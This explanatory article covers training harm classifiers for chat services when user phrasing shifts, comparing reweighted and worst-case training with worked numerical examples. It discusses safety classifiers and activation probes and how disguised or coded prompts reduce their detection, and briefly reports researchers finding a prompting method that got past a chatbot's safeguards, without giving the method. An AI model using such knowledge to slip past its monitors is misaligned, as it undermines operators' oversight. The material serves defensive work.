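# Worst-case training and reweighted training for harm classifiers when user prompts change in unknown ways

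## What goes wrong for a harm classifier when users change how they phrase prompts?

A harm classifier is a model that scores a prompt, reply or comment for harmfulness and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Chat services run these classifiers on users' prompts and the chatbot's replies, and publishers and social platforms run them on comments. A developer trains the classifier on labelled text from before some date. After that date, people pick up slang, find new uses for a chatbot and learn new ways to disguise requests, so the same classifier's error rates change. There are two standard ways to address this during training. Reweighted training multiplies each example's loss by a weight, so that the old data resemble a guess about future prompts. Worst-case training minimises the largest expected loss over a set of possible futures.

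### What the classifier reads and where it sits

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trains one model that takes a prompt, with or without a reply, and judges whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the chatbot complied. The model bases its harm judgement on a score between 0 and 1. The operator decides what happens after a flag. When a biology classifier raises a flag on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the service passes the request to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using small, fast classifiers to find content related to areas such as biology and self-harm, then a slower reasoning model to review it.

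Publishers and platforms have used Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, to score comments for toxicity. Its last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers also relied on its scores, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure.

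Three designs of harm classifier are common in 2026. A small encoder, which takes the least compute to run on plain text, is a language model that reads the whole input in one pass and outputs a label without generating text. Na's encoder has 395 million parameters and was trained on about 127,000 labelled conversations. A fine-tuned language-model guard usually has several billion parameters and writes its verdict as text, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the chatbot's activations, the internal numbers the chatbot computes anyway while processing a prompt. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters, built for Reflection AI's model Beam. Google DeepMind runs probes in Gemini, and OpenAI added them to its safeguards against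 cyber abuse for GPT-5.6.

Operators can also chain these designs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. The combined system used the language model for fewer than 10% of inputs and still missed fewer harmful prompts than the language model alone.

Ordinary classifiers of every design have to infer what counts as harmful from labeled examples, a weakness OpenAI has described. The developer labels thousands of examples according to a written policy, but the classifier is not given the policy, so it learns whatever the harmful examples have in common. If most of them put the request bluntly, the classifier learns bluntness as part of the rule. Newer guards such as gpt-oss-safeguard take the policy as input each time they are used, though OpenAI has found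 that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform them.

### Average loss, the threshold and the two error rates

The usual way to fit a classifier is average-loss training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation or ERM. Take n training examples, each a text xᵢ with a label yᵢ that is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. A loss function ℓ measures how badly the classifier with parameters θ scores an example. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label: a harmful prompt with a score of 0.9 costs 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. Training looks for the θ that minimises the mean,

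L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

Every example counts equally in the average training loss, so a prompt style's influence depends on how often it appears in the data. As Michel stresses in the thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a low average loss on the training data is good evidence of a low average loss on new data only when both come from the same distribution. Some developers adjust the weights in this average. For instance, Alfano and colleagues gave harmful and benign passages equal weight in each training step, regardless of how many there were of each.

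A harm classifier gives each input a score and flags inputs that score above a threshold. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it misses, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. Operators therefore often choose a false-positive rate they can accept, then measure how much harm the classifier catches at that rate. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to flag at most 5% of benign conversations in a validation set, which is data held back from training for such choices. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model reading the text. Anthropic instead accepted many false positives when it launched Fable 5, blocking nearly all biology questions to miss fewer dangerous ones.

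The classifier's threshold, like its parameters, depends on past prompts. Suppose one in ten benign validation prompts is a request for fiction, and the classifier flags 23% of those and 3% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is 5%, as intended. If requests for fiction rise to four in ten benign prompts, the same classifier at the same threshold flags 11% of benign prompts.

In a case from June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and Anthropic trained an improved classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. This change of phrasing happened in a real chat service, but Anthropic describes no comparison of training methods there, so we cannot tell from this case how reweighted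 or worst-case training would have performed.

### Four kinds of change

Changes in how users write can cause several different problems, and a remedy for one can be useless for another. To distinguish them, we can split the distribution of labelled prompts into parts. Here p(x) is how often each prompt appears, p(y | x) is the chance that a given prompt is harmful under the operator's policy, p(y) is the overall share of harmful and benign prompts, and p(x | y) is what the prompts in each class look like.

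**Covariate shift** changes the distribution of prompts, p(x), but not the probability that a given prompt is harmful, p(y | x). For example, if a writing competition brings in thousands of people who want help with crime stories, story prompts become more common, but any particular story prompt is as harmful as it was before.

**Label shift** is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. After a burst of bad publicity, for example, the share of harmful prompts might rise from 1% to 5%, while harmful and benign prompts are each phrased as before. The classifier's two error rates stay the same because each is measured within one class, but the share of flags that are correct changes. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of benign ones. If 1% of 10,000 prompts are harmful, it produces 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about 15% of its flags are correct.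 If 5% are harmful, it produces 450 correct flags and 475 false ones, so nearly half are correct.

**Support mismatch** means that the new prompts include kinds absent from the training data. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a cut in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, and hiding one can mislead investors. A guard whose training data used the word only for hair would have no examples of the financial meaning to learn from. Developers can also leave out some kinds of prompts because training on them is too expensive. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost over ten times as much, and found that existing probe designs generalised badly to long prompts. Their test sets represented changes expected in production, but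 they compared probe designs and training data rather than reweighted and worst-case training.

Textbooks tend to treat covariate shift and support mismatch, where some kinds of test input are missing from the training data, as the same problem. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. The labels stay fixed, as the definition requires, but if the training set contains no cartoons, giving some photographs more weight will not add any. For choosing between training methods, this missing data matters more than the fact that both problems are called covariate shift.

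**A change of policy** alters p(y | x), the correct label for a given text. This is called concept shift. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform RedNote on hostility between men and women. A policy change altered the labels of 10,000 posts, though their text stayed the same. Anthropic's biology update was partly a policy change too. Staff rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Missing context can have a similar effect. Michel gives the example of slurs that some speakers have reclaimed, where the right label depends on who is speaking and can't be determined from the text alone.

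The two training methods claim different amounts of this territory.

| Change | Reweighted training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes, if the guess about the new prompts is good | Yes, if the set of possible futures includes the new prompts |
| Label shift | Yes, if the guess about the new harmful share is good | Yes, if the set includes that share |
| Support mismatch | No | Mostly no; some versions reach inputs close to the training data |
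| Change of policy | No | No |

Reweighted training does not correct for support mismatch, where future prompts include some that the training data do not cover. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that ideal weights (density ratios, which compare how likely an input is in future and in past data) make the weighted training loss equal the true future loss if the training data cover everything the future contains. If they do not, the weighted loss is too low for every classifier because it leaves out the unseen prompts. Worst-case training considers only the futures in its uncertainty set, the collection over which it maximizes the loss. Many popular sets contain only reweighted versions of the training data, so they leave out unseen prompts too.

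Worst-case training does not solve the problem of a policy change, even if the uncertainty set includes both policies. If a prompt is harmful under one policy and benign under the other, any confident score is badly wrong under one of them. With cross-entropy, the score that minimises the worse of the two losses is exactly 0.5, so the classifier learns to favour neither label on such prompts. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the link between inputs and labels, and that the model has to learn about such changes afterwards, possibly from new labelled examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the broader point that no algorithm can be robust to all kinds of shift without some assumption about what stays stable.

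### Three groups of prompts and an unknown month

A small invented example makes the choice concrete. An operator has 10,000 labelled training prompts. Of these, 9,000 are plain requests (group A), 800 use fictional framing, asking for something as part of a story (group B), and 200 use coded wording, with stand-in terms for the thing meant (group C). Every group contains both harmful and benign prompts. If L_A, L_B and L_C are the classifier's mean losses on the three groups, average-loss training minimises

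0.90 · L_A + 0.08 · L_B + 0.02 · L_C.

An improvement of 0.01 on plain requests counts as much here as an improvement of 0.45 on coded ones. When the classifier cannot do well on both, it does worse on the coded requests in group C.

Suppose a classifier finishes training with losses of 0.1 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.9 on C. Its average loss is 0.132, which looks good. If next month's prompts are 60% A, 10% B and 30% C, the same classifier's average loss is 0.36. A smaller shift is easier to miss. If coded wording (C) rises from 2% to 6% of prompts and plain requests (A) fall by the same amount, only four prompts in a hundred change, but the average loss rises by about a quarter. *DriftGuard* (2026), a framework for keeping toxicity classifiers up to date, is motivated by the concern that coded harmful language can increase while the overall distribution of text changes only modestly.

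Michel calls a change in the proportions of fixed groups a sub-population shift. Here it is also a covariate shift, because a prompt's wording determines its group and each prompt keeps its label. It is not a label shift, even if the overall share of harmful prompts rises with group C, because the wording of harmful prompts as a class would also change. The example would pose a harder problem if users adopted a code that appears nowhere in the 200 coded prompts, which is a support mismatch, or if the operator decided to allow violent fiction it used to forbid, which is a change of policy.

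The operator does not know next month's mix, but can guess it, say 60% A, 10% B and 30% C, and train as though the 10,000 prompts had arrived in those proportions. Alternatively, the operator can list every mix that seems possible and train for the one the classifier handles worst.

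## How does reweighting to a guessed target work, and what must it know?

If the operator guesses a mix of 60% plain requests, 10% fictional framing and 30% coded wording, dividing each guessed share by its share of the training data (90%, 8% and 2%) gives the weights: 0.67 for every plain request, 1.25 for every fictional one and 15 for every coded one. For the classifier whose losses on the three groups are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the weighted average loss over the old data is

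0.90 · 0.67 · 0.1 + 0.08 · 1.25 · 0.3 + 0.02 · 15 · 0.9 = 0.36,

which is also its average loss on the guessed mix.

### The identity behind the weights

The match is no accident. Let p(x) again be how often a prompt x appears in the training data, and q(x) how often it appears in the target distribution, the mix of prompts the classifier will actually meet. The ideal weight is the density ratio, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Under covariate shift, p(y | x) is the same in both distributions. Summing over all prompts and labels, the target's expected loss is

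E_q[ℓ] = Σ q(x) · p(y | x) · ℓ(θ; x, y)

= Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · p(y | x) · ℓ(θ; x, y)

= E_p[w(x) · ℓ(θ; x, y)].

The first line relies on the labels staying fixed. The second multiplies and divides by p(x), which works only if the training data cover the target, so that p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. In practice the operator replaces the last expectation with an average over the n training examples and minimises

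L_w(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

For a fixed classifier and correct weights, the expected value of this average over possible training sets equals the target loss.

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied this identity to model fitting. The identity comes from importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution from samples of another. The paper also showed when weighting helps. If no setting of the model's parameters fits every kind of input, the model must make errors on some of them, and the weights influence which. With enough data, the density ratio is the best weight. With a moderate amount, the best weights lie between the density ratio and equal weights. If some setting does fit every kind of input, equal weights are best because unequal ones only add noise. Large neural networks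 can often fit all their training data, and in that case the effect of the weights can fade as training goes on.

### Where the weights come from

Setting the group shares by hand, as above, requires a group label for every training example and a guess about the future shares. It also assumes that the prompts within each group will resemble those in the training data. If next month's coded prompts use different stand-in terms from the 200 in the training data, a weight of 15 emphasizes the wrong examples.

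With a sample of recent prompts, the operator can estimate the weights instead, for example by training a second classifier to tell old prompts from recent ones. This requires no harm labels. If the two samples are equally large and this classifier gives an old prompt a probability c of being recent, the prompt's weight is c/(1 − c). A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and 0.999 gives 999, so a small error in a probability near 1 causes a large error in the weight. The weights also reflect anything that dates a prompt, whether or not it relates to harm. Mentioning a newly released phone raises a prompt's weight just as a new euphemism for a weapon does.

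*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls one version of this approach a heuristic without theoretical justification. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) says that analyses of such methods usually make the strong assumption that the true ratio has a particular mathematical form.

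Kernel mean matching uses the same two samples but skips the second classifier. It represents each prompt by a list of features φ(x) and picks the weights that bring the weighted average of the old prompts' features as close as possible to the plain average of the recent ones. That is, it minimises

‖ (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) · Σⱼ φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

over n old prompts x and m recent prompts x′. Matching a few averages does not pin down the density ratio, as Kimura and Hino (2024) point out in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, so the method uses a kernel, a similarity function that stands in for an unlimited list of features. The price is computation, which grows with the cube of the number of examples. Lipton and colleagues could run a version of it on only about 8,000 images of handwritten digits. Other methods fit the ratio directly, for instance by least squares.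 For all of them, Kimura and Hino warn, accuracy deteriorates badly when the two distributions are far apart, and a big change in phrasing is when an operator most needs the weights.

Label shift is easier to handle because it calls for only two weights, one for harmful examples and one for benign ones. Lipton and colleagues estimate them from the classifier's confusion matrix C, which records how often each combination of verdict and true label occurs in held-out training data. If μ lists how often each verdict occurs on recent unlabelled prompts, then

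C · w = μ,

and solving for w gives the weights. Take the classifier from the earlier example, which misses 10% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of benign ones. When 1% of prompts are harmful, it flags 5.85% of all prompts. If the flag rate rises to 9.25%, the only harmful share that fits is 5%, so harmful examples get a weight of 5 and benign ones 0.96. The operator has found this without labelling a single new prompt.

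The calculation goes wrong if the kinds of harmful or benign prompts change. Suppose the harmful share stays at 1%, but a surge in requests for fiction raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 11%, as in the earlier example. The overall flag rate becomes about 11.8%. Because the calculation assumes label shift, it would give a harmful share of 8%, and the operator would train for eight times the actual share. Lipton and colleagues suggest a check: reweight the old inputs with the estimated weights and test whether they now resemble the new ones. In this case they would not, because the reweighted inputs would still contain too few requests for fiction.

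The method also needs training examples of both classes, and a classifier that flags harmful prompts at a different rate from benign ones. If the two rates are close, the estimates are noisy and can be negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set them to zero. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a later variant that penalises weights far from 1. The original experiments simulated shifts on small image datasets, which are quite different from user prompts. An operator who knows the new share of harmful prompts can also correct the classifier's scores for it without retraining.

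All the estimation methods need inputs from the target, and none are available when the future is truly unknown. Shalizi, in his 2012 notes on the theory of importance weighting, treats the weights as given, since estimating them is as hard as estimating a probability density. A chat service also has no sample of next month's prompts to estimate from. It has plenty of last month's prompts, but using them amounts to guessing that next month will be similar. Lipton and colleagues note that a longer window of past data gives a steadier but more outdated estimate. Setting the shares by hand requires no sample, but it relies on the operator's judgement instead.

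### What the weights cost

Even perfect weights have a price. Suppose the operator guesses a mix of 50% A, 40% B and 10% C, so the weights are 0.56, 5 and 5. The 1,000 examples in groups B and C now make up half of the weighted average, and the 9,000 in group A make up the other half. The average depends more heavily on fewer examples, so it varies more from one training set to another. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

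n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

When the weights average 1, as ideal weights do, the effective sample size is n divided by the mean squared weight. Here the mean squared weight is 0.90 · 0.56² + 0.08 · 5² + 0.02 · 5² = 2.78, so the 10,000 examples provide about as much information as 3,600 drawn from the guessed mix.

Where the guess moves to matters more than how far it moves. A guess of 40% A, 10% B and 50% C takes only ten more points away from plain requests, but it puts them and most of group B's share on the rarest group. The weights become 0.44, 1.25 and 25, the mean squared weight is 12.8, and the effective sample size drops to about 780. Each coded prompt now counts 56 times as much as a plain one. This also magnifies labelling mistakes among the coded prompts, where annotators presumably find the harm harder to recognise.

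Survey statisticians use the same formula and credit it to Leslie Kish. It assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being averaged, according to the documentation of *balance* (2023), a Python package for weighting survey samples. That assumption is doubtful here because coded prompts have both the largest weights and the largest losses. If the standard deviation of the losses is also three times as large on coded prompts as on other prompts, reweighting to the second guess is equivalent to having only about 440 fresh examples drawn in the guessed proportions.

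*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) retraces the approximations behind the formula and finds more faults. The formula leaves out the loss function, so it can't show when the same weights estimate one average well and another very badly. Its result also never falls below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. The figures of 3,600 and 780 are useful for comparing guesses, but they don't guarantee any level of accuracy.

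Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, do give a guarantee, for the case where the weights are known exactly. Take a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, and a classifier h chosen before seeing the m training examples. Let M be the largest possible weight and d₂ the mean squared weight. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true target loss R(h) and the weighted training loss R̂_w(h) satisfy

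R(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2M · log(1/δ) / (3m) + √(2 · d₂ · log(1/δ) / m).

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the two added terms total 0.025 for unweighted data, 0.042 for the 50/40/10 guess and 0.093 for the 40/10/50 guess. Nearly all of each total comes from the square-root term, which depends on m and d₂ only through the ratio m/d₂, the effective sample size. Choosing the best of many classifiers after seeing the data widens the margin.

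The three-group example is a favourable case for reweighting because its largest weight is known and finite. If the operator weights individual prompts by a density ratio, there may be no largest weight. Shalizi illustrates this with two bell curves of equal width and slightly different centres, whose ratio grows without limit in one tail. Cortes and colleagues show that learning can still succeed if the mean squared weight is finite, though their guaranteed margin shrinks more slowly, in proportion to m^(−3/8) instead of m^(−1/2).

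They also show that weighting can fail badly otherwise. In a simulated two-dimensional task, it worked well when the training data were spread 0.75 times as widely as the target data. When they were spread only 0.3 times as widely, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples. The training data covered the whole target in both cases, but in the second a few extreme points received nearly all the weight.

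### Clipping and flattening

The common remedy is to weaken the weights. Clipping replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. Flattening raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, which pulls large and small weights towards 1; λ = 1 keeps the full weights and λ = 0 gives average-loss training. Both introduce bias, because the weighted loss no longer estimates the loss on the guessed target. The table shows what it estimates instead when each remedy is applied to the 40/10/50 guess and the weights are rescaled to average 1, using the same classifier with group losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9.

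| Weights | Mix the classifier in effect trains for (A/B/C) | Effective sample size | Estimated target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40/10/50 | 780 | 0.52 |
| Clipped at 10 | 57/14/29 | 2,130 | 0.36 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 76/11/13 | 6,230 | 0.22 |
| None | 90/8/2 | 10,000 | 0.13 |

Both remedies in effect train the classifier for a smaller change than the one guessed. If the guess of 50% coded prompts is right, the flattened weights understate how badly the classifier does by more than half. If the guess overstates the change, they correct part of the mistake. An operator who is unsure of the guess therefore has a reason to flatten the weights besides reducing variance.

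Whether clipping helps depends on why some weights are large. In a simulated task by Cortes and colleagues, clipping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the classifier worse. Those weights were correct, so clipping them removed information about the target. Clipping should help more when the large weights are estimation errors, such as those produced when an overconfident old-versus-recent classifier gives a score of 0.999. Cortes and colleagues had more success averaging the weights within bands of similar size and choosing the number of bands by cross-validation. The classifier then needed fewer examples to learn than it did with full weights.

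### Two developments in 2026

Liu and colleagues address density ratios that have no upper limit and that the operator must estimate. In such cases the training data contain every kind of target prompt, but some kinds are so rare that their weights can be arbitrarily large. The procedure has three steps. It first estimates a relative ratio, which compares the target with a blend of old and new data:

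r(x) = q(x) / [(1 − α) · p(x) + α · q(x)].

This ratio cannot exceed 1/α, so it is easier to estimate. The second step caps the estimate just below that limit, and the third converts it back to an ordinary weight, w = (1 − α) · r / (1 − α · r). With α = 0.5, a weight of 25 corresponds to r = 1.92, and a weight of 99 to r = 1.98. The cap matters because, for large weights, a small error in r becomes a large error in w.

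The paper proves that the estimated weights approach the true ones as the unlabelled samples grow, provided the relative ratio is smooth enough and very large weights are rare enough. Its error bound shrinks only if the mean of some power of the weights higher than the fourth is finite, a stricter condition than the finite mean square required in the older theory. If the mean of every power is finite, a model trained with the estimated weights can learn at almost the best rate theory allows even when the ratio is known, but the unlabelled samples must be much larger than the labelled one. In the hardest case the theorem covers, their size must grow with the square of the number of labelled examples. Ignoring constants, 10,000 labelled prompts would require around 100 million unlabelled ones from each period. A large chat service might have that many, but only for past months. The theorems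 concern kernel methods that predict a number under squared loss, which differ greatly from neural classifiers that read text. The paper also notes that the capping and the conversion leave some bias in the weights, and leaves removing it to future work.

Earlier methods pick a single value of λ. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) instead fits a model for each value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and averages the models, using a formula that estimates error on the target to set each model's share. In simulations with 50 to 200 labelled examples, the unweighted model did well when data were few and noisy, and models with stronger weighting caught up as the noise fell. The averaged model stayed competitive throughout.

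They then tested the methods on US birth records, using models fitted to 2016 data to predict birth weights in 2024. Each of the 1,000 runs used 50 to 200 labelled records from 2016 and 1,000 unlabelled ones from 2024. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same run, averaged over all runs, in thousandths of a square kilogram.

| Method | 50 labelled records | 200 labelled records |
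|---|---|---|
| Averaging over λ | 10.3 | 0.51 |
| No weighting | 11.2 | 0.88 |
| Full weights, clipped at the 90th percentile | 14.2 | 0.97 |
| Full weights | 14.2 | 0.99 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, and clipping barely helped. The data reflect a real change over eight years, not a simulated one, so the result is a useful caution for anyone planning to reweight old prompts. However, the test covered only linear models on at most a few hundred tabular records, with no text and no worst-case training. A harm classifier with 10,000 examples would suffer less from noise, though with an effective sample size of 780 it would be closer to these conditions than the size of its dataset suggests. The averaging also relies on unlabelled records from 2024, both to estimate the weights and to decide how far to trust them. An operator preparing for prompts that nobody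 has written yet would have to choose both the guessed target and λ by judgement.

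## How does worst-case training work, and who chooses the worst case?

With worst-case training the operator can name many possible mixes of prompts without deciding which is likeliest. The method solves

min_θ max_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where 𝒬 is the uncertainty set and each Q in it is one possible distribution of labelled prompts. For any classifier θ, the inner maximum is its expected loss on whichever distribution in the set it handles worst. The outer minimum picks the classifier for which that loss is lowest. If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, this is average-loss training. If it contains only a guessed target, it is reweighted training.

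Researchers often describe the formula as a game. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) has a learner select a model, after which an adversary chooses the worst change to the data. The adversary is a calculation, not a malicious user. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann call the adversary's step, the inner maximum, "nature's subproblem". They trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

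Most real users are not trying to raise the classifier's loss, so an actual month will usually be milder than the worst one in 𝒬. If next month's distribution is in 𝒬, the expected loss is guaranteed not to exceed the maximum over 𝒬. Outside 𝒬 there is no guarantee. The adversary can pick only from the set the operator defines, so in practice the operator chooses the worst case. Making the set as large as possible would extend the guarantee, but Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that very general sets can produce "overly pessimistic models" that prepare for implausible distributions.

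### Sets that only reweight the training data

Many uncertainty sets are balls, which contain every distribution within a chosen radius of the training distribution. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats two kinds as canonical, f-divergence balls and Wasserstein balls. For a finite list of categories, *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) defines the f-divergence of a new mix q from an old mix p as

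D_f(q, p) = Σ_g p_g · f(q_g / p_g),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ratio q_g / p_g is the density ratio again, so the divergence measures how far the weights are from 1. The choice f(t) = t · log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_g q_g · log(q_g / p_g).

Take a KL ball of radius 0.6 around the training mix of 90% plain requests (A), 8% fictional framing (B) and 2% coded wording (C). For the mix 50/40/10 the divergence is

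0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.08) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.02) = 0.51,

so the ball contains it. The mix 40/10/50 has a divergence of 1.31 and lies outside. The operator's first guess, 60/10/30, only just fits at 0.59. A radius of 0.6 therefore covers 30% coded prompts but not 50%, which is hard to see from the number itself.

Finding the worst distribution in a KL ball sounds like a large search, but it reduces to choosing one number. A formula due to Donsker and Varadhan, which Kuhn and colleagues prove in their survey, implies that for any τ > 0

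E_Q[ℓ] ≤ τ · KL(Q, P) + τ · log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)],

where P is the training distribution. Every Q in the ball has a divergence of at most the radius ρ, so replacing KL(Q, P) with ρ gives a ceiling on the worst loss. Choosing the τ that makes this ceiling lowest gives the worst loss exactly:

max_{KL(Q, P) ≤ ρ} E_Q[ℓ] = min_{τ > 0} { τρ + τ · log E_P[exp(ℓ/τ)] }.

The right-hand side, called the dual form, needs only the training data. In the worst distribution, each example's weight is proportional to its original share times exp(ℓ/τ), so it grows exponentially with the example's loss. If every prompt has its group's mean loss, a radius of 0.6 gives τ ≈ 0.26 for the classifier with losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 on the three groups. The worst mix is then about 59/11/30, with an expected loss of 0.36. This is close to the mix the operator guessed, but the weights come from the classifier's losses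 rather than a forecast. If training lowers the loss on coded prompts, the worst mix shifts toward other prompts, while the weights in reweighted training stay fixed.

Choosing f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ² divergence, which equals the mean squared weight minus 1 and so determines the effective sample size. With 10,000 examples, a χ² ball of radius 4 contains exactly the mixes whose weights would leave an effective sample size of at least 2,000. As long as no weight would have to be negative, the worst loss in the ball is the mean loss plus √(radius × variance of the loss). Training on this worst loss therefore penalises uneven losses as well as high ones.

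Conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the weights directly. In the definition that Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) use in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, no example's weight may exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1 the cap is 10, so coded prompts can grow from 2% to at most 20%. The worst distribution gives the full weight of 10 to the tenth of the data with the highest losses and nothing to the rest. CVaR also has a dual form,

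CVaR_α = min_η { η + (1/α) · E_P[max(ℓ − η, 0)] },

in which η acts as a cutoff, and only the part of each loss above it counts.

The table gives the worst mix in each set for the same classifier.

| Uncertainty set | Worst mix (A/B/C) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training mix only | 90/8/2 | 0.13 |
| KL ball, radius 0.6 | 59/11/30 | 0.36 |
| χ² ball, radius 4 | 43/30/27 | 0.38 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0/80/20 | 0.42 |
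| All mixes of the three groups | 0/0/100 | 0.90 |

A set with a higher worst loss can still exclude mixes that a milder set includes. CVaR at 0.1 allows a month with no plain requests, but it excludes 60/10/30 because that mix needs a weight of 15 on coded prompts. An operator who expects coded wording to spread while plain requests remain common would do better with the KL ball.

*Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* uses a standard statistical method, a chi-squared test, to set the radius so that the ball contains the true mix behind the sample with a chosen confidence. This covers the error in measuring the old mix, but not a change in what users write. For three groups, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the KL radius is 0.0003, which would allow coded prompts to rise from 2% to about 2.4%. A radius of 0.6 is 2,000 times as large. The operator has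 to choose it by judgement, as with a guessed target, because no test on old data will produce it.

### Naming the groups, and the group DRO algorithm

A ball around individual examples gives the adversary a great deal of freedom, since it can raise the weight of any prompt by itself. It may also achieve little: Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, cite an earlier proof that f-divergence balls without further structure lead back to the average-loss classifier under classification losses. Group DRO restricts the adversary to moving weight between groups that the operator has named. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of those groups. The loss on a mixture is an average of the group losses, and an average cannot exceed its largest member, so the objective simplifies to

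min_θ max_g E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g].

The method needs a group label for every training example, but not once the classifier is in use. Sagawa and colleagues formed their groups by combining an attribute with the correct label. With three types of prompt, a harm classifier built this way would have six groups, and harmful coded prompts would be in a different group from benign ones. If each type were a single group and few coded prompts were benign, the classifier could do well on coded prompts overall while flagging most of the benign ones.

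The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, each with equal chance, and a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q · ℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss and η_q is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Adjust the classifier to reduce the example's loss, in proportion to the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ.

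To simplify, suppose all the groups update at once. Three groups have losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, equal starting weights and a step size of 1. The multipliers are 1.11, 1.65 and 2.72, and after rescaling the weights are about 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. If the losses did not change, a second update would give 0.11, 0.24 and 0.65. In practice, the classifier trains hardest on the third group, so that group's loss falls, and its weight starts to shrink once its loss is the lowest of the three.

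Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which focused on whichever group was currently worst, was unstable in some settings. Their version shifts focus between groups gradually and adds less than 5% to training time. For convex losses, they prove that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the proof does not cover a modern harm classifier.

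If a large network can fit every training example, all the group losses approach zero and the adversary's choice of group has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO then did no better than average-loss training on new data from the worst group. It helped once they stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. On MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they stopped training early, and worst-group accuracy was 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with average-loss training. MultiNLI contains real text, but the groups were known in advance and the data didn't change over time.

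A classifier also tends to do worse on new data than on training data for small groups. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With C = 1, the added amounts are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 for groups of 9,000, 800 and 200 prompts. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on a set of bird photographs. They did not try it on MultiNLI.

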